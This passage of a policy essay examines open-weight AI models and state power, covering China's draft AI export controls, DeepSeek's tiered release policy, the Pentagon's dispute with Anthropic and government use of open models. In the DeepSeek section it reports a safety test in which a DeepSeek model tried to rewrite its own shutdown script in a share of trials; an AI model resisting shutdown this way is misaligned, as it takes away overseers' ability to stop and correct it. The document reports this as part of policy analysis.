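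K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten. A developer can stay under the size threshold by building a smaller model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4, but would have to make the model worse to avoid the ranking threshold. Which models meet the ranking threshold depends heavily on which ranking officials use. Even so, a Chinese model good enough to satisfy premise 3 will usually count as a restricted technology.

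The entries for agents are also broad. One covers technology that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and meets certain speed and consistency standards. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so 60 is a modest number for serious research.

Some technologies would be banned from export altogether, including models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and agents mainly for defence or critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover some designs for stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

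### Hosted access and open releases

The ministry said the controls cover a model when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* and Xinhua, the state news agency, report how this would apply to different ways of supplying a model.

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
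|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as a website or app | No export licence needed |
| Lightweight version on a customer's own device | No export licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse |

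This is almost the opposite of Washington's position in June, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. China's rule fits the technology better, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the server. It also gives the ministry notice of open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft exempts past releases and would give future ones automatic licences, which the ministry promises to grant almost as soon as a company applies. But companies would still have to apply, and the ministry can revise the catalogue. If officials later wanted to stop open releases, they could make the licence discretionary without building a new system.

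The entries on hacking might give them another way to do it. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws with AI. These entries probably target specialised tools, but a strong general model can do the same work, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did in its attacks on the Firefox browser. If officials decided that such a model fell under the ban, its developer could not get a licence.

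### Registration and the first releases under it

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and includes exports that were already under way.

The ministry can require a company to register in other cases by sending a notice. The notice resembles the American is-informed letter, but that letter requires a company to obtain permission.

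On the registration form, a company states the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. This suits a sale to one customer, but a company that posts weights for anyone to download cannot name its recipients. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered anyway. By 22 October both had completed open releases and licensed their technology for use abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the approval.

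Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the duty was in force, so the new procedure did not stop the release of the best open model of the autumn. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can". These releases support that reading, but they came within weeks of a promise to be lenient and tell us little about how officials would treat a much stronger model.

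### Whether a developer could leave China

A developer that disliked the rules might try to move abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, tried this in the summer of 2025 by moving its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong recounts that several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again.

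Manus had already left China when Beijing stopped the sale, so moving abroad did not put it outside the Chinese government's reach. China has since tightened its rules on outbound investment and now requires companies to register when control of a listed technology passes to a foreigner. A Moonshot founder who wanted to publish models from Singapore against Beijing's wishes would have to expect similar treatment.

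Beijing would also need to pressure only a few companies. Alibaba makes Qwen and backs Moonshot, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Beijing could affect two of the most important sources of open weights through a private meeting with Alibaba, without publishing a rule.

### DeepSeek's own rules for release

DeepSeek set its own limits on 3 December, in a 12-page policy on what it calls systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company says it is still committed to open weights. But it will now decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights.

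The company assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
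| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis of critical dangers, measures to reduce risk, tests without external safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | The ethics committee's approval and an analysis showing a margin of safety below critical thresholds |

DeepSeek tests its models without external safeguards because people who download the weights do not get the filters on the company's servers. A week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

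A release that raises the level of capability available to everyone in one of the four areas will be at least L2, so the policy is strictest about the releases on which premise 2 depends. But the standard changes with what other developers have already released. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 can immediately become L1. One permissive developer could therefore lower the barrier to release for DeepSeek and anyone else who adopted the same policy.

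The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the strongest models. Outsiders could therefore struggle to tell whether the ethics committee held back a model because it was dangerous or because an official had asked. DeepSeek could also comply with such a request easily, because it decides separately whether to release a model's weights and could keep selling the hosted version.

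### Whether open models threaten the Party

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close its models once they begin to help dissidents. Organising against the Party requires reaching other people, and the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese citizens check users' identities and monitor what they do, so a model that helps a dissident write a good leaflet can't hide who posted it.

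Hosted AI services inside China must follow strict rules on political content, so a dissident would want a private copy of a model. Webster replies that running the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that training has already built some political discipline into the weights. He adds that if discontent spread enough to overwhelm the police, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

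The October draft gives this argument some support. It limits what leaves the country, and concentrates on very large models, hacking, sensitive data and chips. A government worried about dissidents would want to limit what people inside China could download, including models small enough for a laptop. This is only modest evidence, because rules on domestic downloads would not belong in an export catalogue.

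Webster's point about hardware is weaker, because a dissident may not need the best model. A model that fits on a laptop is enough to translate foreign news, search leaked files or help a family prepare for a trial, all without posting anything on a monitored platform. Such a model could help people document repression or cope with it, though it would not solve the problem of reaching a crowd. Chinese people abroad can also run larger models without the same surveillance.

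A leader may have more to fear from powerful insiders than from dissidents. Forethought's theory of coups is mainly about these insiders, both rivals and institutions, and some of them have the staff and chips to use a large model. But published weights would not help them much in China. Alibaba, for example, can already use its own unreleased models, and its managers need the state's permission to do business.

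If Webster is right, the Chinese leadership tolerates open weights partly because they do not restrain it. That would count against premise 5 in the country that publishes most of the best open models. It would also make the supply less secure, since Beijing might stop tolerating them if they began to help the Party's opponents.

### The danger from hacking

Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for Beijing to close its models, though such attacks had not led it to do so by August. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar prediction, telling the South China Morning Post that as open models approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release (Shen 2026).

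That decision may come soon. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so an open model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. Barry's October measurement already put GLM-5.3 on a par with closed models from March or April. The next large releases from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek will therefore test Beijing's tolerance much more than the models it has allowed so far did.

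Beijing could restrict open models without stopping all releases, by letting companies publish models that are weak at hacking and sell the stronger versions as hosted services. Foreign users would still get useful open models, but those models would fall further behind in hacking, one of the skills that matter most in a contest with a state.

### Political content in the weights

The Chinese state can also influence what open models say. CAISI's 2025 tests found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives roughly four times as often as the American models tested. Some of this behaviour is in the weights, so it remains when someone abroad runs the model on their own machine.

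Censorship in an open model is not necessarily permanent. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to answer political questions that the original avoided. But refusals are fairly easy to find and correct, because the user sees that the model has not answered. A slanted summary of a border dispute is harder to notice, and few newspapers would pay someone to look for every such slant.

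This influence gives Beijing much less power than control over a hosted service would. If a foreign newspaper has downloaded a model, Chinese officials can't change that copy after a dispute with the paper or find out from the weights what its reporters ask. They can affect what a model learns before its release, but a careful user can test for this and partly change it.

### Who else would keep publishing

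Suppose Beijing had stopped all new releases on 3 December. On that date, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind.

If American open developers kept the same distance from the closed frontier, they would reach K3.1 Pro's level after:

177 − 93 = 84 days

The best available open model would not improve until late February 2027. After that, the lag would stay at about 177 days, almost double the previous lag. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as assumed earlier, the leader's cost advantage would rise from about 1.9 times to 3.5 times.

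The actual effect could be larger, because American developers would lose new Chinese open models that they could use to improve their own. It could also be smaller if customers who wanted open weights started paying Amazon or OpenAI. Either way, there would still be open models, but they would be further behind, and most of the best ones would come from companies that the US government can reach.

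European developers would then matter more, and they may have enough chips to replace part of the supply. Mistral's French cluster has about 34,500 H100-equivalents. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate the cluster would reach the Chinese draft's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in:

10²⁶ / (34,500 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7.2 million seconds

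That is about 12 weeks. Mistral would need the whole cluster for that time, plus much more computing for experiments, and this calculation doesn't show whether its researchers could match Moonshot's. But a company that neither Washington nor Beijing controls could at least carry out the final training run.

### Two governments acting together

Premise 2 could also fail if the American and Chinese governments agreed to restrict releases, despite their rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals, but both supported the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons because each wanted fewer other countries to have them.

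The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. None of these steps restricts open weights. But when the Chinese commerce ministry explained its October draft, it called for talks with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control, Xinhua reported. Treating these as shared risks at least leaves room for an agreement on the spread of AI.

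Such an agreement would be easier to check than most agreements on AI, because publishing a powerful model, unlike training one, can't be kept secret. Each government would notice a forbidden release within hours, although it could not undo it. Both also have the beginnings of an enforcement system, with registration in China and voluntary testing before release in the United States.

China and the United States still have different interests. China uses open models to win customers from American companies, so a general ban on publishing them would hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic. American companies that sell chips or build on open weights have already persuaded Trump's officials to hold back once. A narrow agreement looks more plausible, perhaps one that bars developers from publishing models above a certain level of skill at hacking or designing biological weapons. Public fear after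 a serious attack would make such an agreement easier to reach.

Even a narrow agreement would give both executives more control at home. Each could reserve the strongest models for its own agencies and approved companies, while its citizens could no longer count on the rival country to publish something similar. Mistral might refuse to comply, but its cluster runs on American chips, and it would need the US government's permission to buy more if the United States extended its licensing rules to France.

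## Case reports: governments as users of open models

An executive can also gain power by using open weights itself. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't need a supplier's consent, and no company can later stop it from using the model for a war or surveillance programme the company objects to. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over such an objection in early 2026, so their dispute is a useful test of how much open weights help a government.

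### How a supplier can refuse

Suppliers of hosted models can restrict even a government's use of them. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic fixed the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but the agency had needed the company's help to do its work.

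The military used a separate version called Claude Gov. Anthropic handed over a finished model and afterwards couldn't see the military's requests, alter the model or switch it off. By January 2026, Anthropic's contract with the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

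| | Ordinary hosted model | Claude Gov on military systems | Open-weight model on the government's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see requests? | Usually | No | No |
| Can it change or disable the running copy? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it forbid some uses? | Yes, by contract and filters | Yes, by contract | Only by licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Who provides a better version? | The supplier | The supplier | Any developer that publishes one |

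The Pentagon therefore already had much of the independence that open weights offer. But the contract still bound it, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the next version.

### The case for open weights as a tool of the state

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out.

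OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said late the same day that his company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force.

The government had just accepted similar restrictions from OpenAI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* takes this as evidence that officials mainly objected to a supplier that could change its policy or withdraw its product while the military depended on it, rather than to the two restrictions. Open weights remove that risk, because a government that holds the files doesn't have to worry about the developer's policies, finances or staff security clearances.

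OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are central to the paper's argument. An agency can train them further on secret data inside a sealed network. The paper predicts that the most important AI systems will develop in such networks, where the public can't measure them. It calls open weights the "primary instrument" of sovereign control.

The mechanism is sound. But the paper also claims that gpt-oss had solved the Pentagon's problem with suppliers before the dispute began, and it names no agency that was running gpt-oss.

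### Whether the Pentagon switched to open models

Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems six months after OpenAI published gpt-oss, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A senior official told Axios that disentangling it would be an "enormous pain". Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He would have had little reason to if a free open-weight model could have done the same work.

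In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products being used in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The department was still finishing the move on 11 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

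Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes staff who had built customised workflows around Claude and learned its particular mistakes. They would have had to start again with any replacement, open or closed, so the delay doesn't prove that open models were too weak.

It is harder to say whether gpt-oss was good enough. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a military system that included Claude suggested and ranked targets in Iran, and American forces struck roughly a thousand of them in the first 24 hours. No one has published a fair comparison, which would give gpt-oss and Claude the same intelligence and check their suggestions against what analysts later learned.

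On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, and interprets the choice of Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up, as a push towards open models. But Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not yet released a model.

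The Pentagon chose closed models for everyday work. In August it added Grok and ChatGPT to an AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The same month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This is partly because the NSA tests new models for the government, but the agency clearly wanted more than the models it could download.

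Open models could still have strengthened the Pentagon's negotiating position by giving it a fallback. But when Hegseth met Anthropic in February, the alternative he mentioned was its competitors. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over it. Competition among closed suppliers seems to have given him most of his leverage.

### Surveillance and weapons

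Anthropic's refusal would have protected Americans only if the government had no other good way to do what the company refused to help with. Open weights affect Anthropic's two prohibitions differently.

Mass surveillance involves a lot of repetitive reading. An agency might want a model to translate and summarise messages, flag names, or match location records with other files. An older model can do much of this adequately, and a government has the chips to run many copies. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Once good open models exist, a refusal by Anthropic does little to stop agencies from using them on such data, although Anthropic's best model might still be more accurate.

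A weapon that chooses its own targets needs to be much more reliable. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that even Claude could not yet do this safely. A weaker open model would probably make more mistakes, so the military would still lose something valuable if the leading developers refused. All of them would have to refuse, however, and the companies in the May agreements had accepted "lawful operational use". Warren notes that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in war.

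The government may also be able to use its power as a customer to make closed suppliers give it similar freedom. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes draft procurement rules that would require AI companies to grant the government irrevocable rights for any lawful use. The paper interprets these rules as a demand for open-weight access by other means. But they also count against its main claim, since an executive that could impose such terms on every supplier would need open weights less.

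### Old copies and new versions

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts. In the Washington appeal, it argued that the models it had supplied had no back door or "kill switch". On 25 September the judges ruled against it two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

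Open weights have the same weakness, since a government that wants a better model must train its old copy further or wait for a new release. The developer could also have trained unwanted behaviour into that release, and many of the best open models come from China. With open models, the Pentagon would have been free of Anthropic's contract, but it would have depended on decisions in Beijing or at American developers such as Nvidia about whether to publish new ones.

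A government that used open models would have several developers to choose from, and more than one contractor could maintain the same model. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites preliminary evidence that open models could help the Pentagon diversify its suppliers and maintain its systems. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter an important technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Anyone who accepts that argument has a good reason to want open weights as insurance.

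In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was meant to address deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the government can overcome a supplier's objections by threatening the next supplier, without needing open weights.

### A small model for soldiers

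Open models have a stronger military advantage in places that no hosted service can reach. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) describes how an enemy with advanced electronic warfare can cut a unit off from its headquarters. A model running on a laptop keeps working without that connection.

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, makes such a model from gpt-oss. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe in *EdgeRunner 20B* how they trained the smaller version, which has about 20 billion weights, on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. They compared the trained model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, on questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, hacking and general military knowledge. They ran each set of questions at three levels of reasoning effort and had another AI model mark the answers.

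Of the 12 comparisons, EdgeRunner's model won three, lost two and tied seven. Some of the tests were too small to separate the models, so a tie doesn't always show that they were equally good. The hacking set, for example, had only 142 questions. At the highest level of effort, the small model made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 on the medical questions, a serious difference for someone treating a wounded soldier.

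The comparison also favours EdgeRunner's model, because it was trained on the kind of military material the questions came from and GPT-5 had no such extra training. The company sells the system and keeps the questions secret, though it offers to let military staff audit them. The results make it plausible that a laptop model can answer a soldier's question about official doctrine as well as a much larger one, but they are little evidence of how well it would choose targets or analyse intelligence.

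There is less evidence that American forces use open models for serious work. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) lists an article that described significant interest from the military and its contractors. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the software company Palantir began offering government agencies a system based on Nemotron that they could control themselves. Neither source identifies an agency that depends on an open model for an important task.

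Congress may be unable to see some of this use. Warren could ask Hegseth for eight contracts because he had announced eight agreements. An agency that downloads gpt-oss signs nothing with OpenAI, so Congress has no contract to request or company to question. The agency still pays for chips and engineers, but a budget line for computers doesn't show which model runs on them. Open weights could therefore make an executive harder to supervise even when they add little to what it can do.

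### Military and police use in China

The best-known early example is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing intelligence that Chinese researchers described in June 2024. The group included members of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They built ChatBIT by further training Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, but this did not stop Chinese researchers from building ChatBIT on a small Llama model. After the tool became widely known in November 2024, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, but it had no way to take the model back from the Chinese government. ChatBIT is good evidence that a developer can't control who uses an open model, but weak evidence that such models add to military power, because the researchers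 did not show that any unit had relied on the tool.

Chinese forces have since turned to Chinese models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. In June an American official said that procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Some local police forces also announced that year that they had installed DeepSeek's models. These reports are better evidence of wide interest than of results, because a tender shows only what an office wanted to buy, and an announcement may describe little more than a chatbot for paperwork.

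For the Chinese government, the main benefit of open weights is convenience. A provincial police office can install DeepSeek on its own computers without sending confidential files to the company or waiting for a special version. The government has less need for open weights as protection against a supplier's refusal, since a Chinese company could hardly refuse the army.

In an essay first published by Truthout, Tim Scott argues that this kind of use will benefit institutions much more than individuals. Anyone can download a model, but agencies already have the records, data centres and specialists to connect it to a surveillance system. He offers little evidence about particular agencies, but the unequal ownership of chips and data supports his general point. The police case illustrates it well, because a citizen with the same model has no comparable files on the police.

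### Smaller states

Smaller governments have used open models to avoid depending on one foreign company. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built versions of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, then released one based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. It could switch from American to Chinese base models without either government's permission. Ukraine chose Gemma that winter as the basis for a national language model. India's technology minister said in January 2025 that the country would host DeepSeek on Indian servers, which would keep users' data away from China.

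These projects weaken any attempt at an external monopoly. If the US government ordered Google to stop serving Ukraine, Ukraine would still have Gemma and the system it had already built. It would lose access to the next version of a closed model, and perhaps to the next version of Gemma.

Chips remain a more effective point of pressure than model weights. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. Her office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei, while DeepSeek's weights remained available. Officials gave no clear reason for the withdrawal, so it is uncertain whether American objections were responsible.

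A state that becomes less dependent on foreign AI may also gain power over its own citizens. The Ukrainian and Indian models could help citizens deal with public offices in their own languages, but could also help those offices process more information about citizens. Scott accepts that open weights may give researchers and organisations in poorer countries some real independence from closed services. Whether the people of those countries gain as much depends on who controls the national model, which in these cases is usually a ministry or a government-funded programme.

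### Courts, legislatures and the press

Institutions meant to check the executive could use open models for the same reason an army does. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the executive agency that buys goods and services for the American government, arranged for Anthropic to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as the executive. When Trump ordered the break with Anthropic, the agency immediately suspended the company's models on its own AI platform. A congressional committee or court with an open model on its own machines could keep using it after such an order.

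But the committee might find that it needed documents more than it needed a model. Warren complained that the Pentagon had refused to give Congress the terms of its AI contracts. An open model could read those contracts in minutes and compare them with the ones Anthropic rejected, but it can't make Hegseth hand them over. A journalist has the same problem until somebody leaks the documents.

A court restrained the executive in the Anthropic dispute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the president and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She relied on the officials' posts and emails, and on a four-page memorandum that the government produced during the lawsuit. A month later the appeal court in Washington applied a broader law and left the Pentagon's separate exclusion in place. Anthropic won part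 of its case because judges could demand evidence and overturn an order. Open weights played no visible part in either decision.

Alex Gladstein's essay gives more direct evidence that a government's critics use open models. Some of the activists it describes use them to organise more safely, which is a real benefit, especially to someone who might otherwise go to prison. But neither his examples nor the national projects show a government abandoning a policy because its critics had an open model. The July 2026 retreat from restrictions on Chinese models comes closer, but officials were responding to companies with money at stake, and the policy they dropped was about the models themselves.

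Cases where an open model helped restrain an executive would be hard to detect. A newspaper rarely explains which software helped it search a leak, and a ministry that drops a plan after an awkward story won't credit a language model. The lack of known cases is therefore not strong evidence that open models cannot restrain an executive. But without them, premise 5 still rests mainly on theory, while armies and police forces have at least begun to describe what they want to do with the same models.
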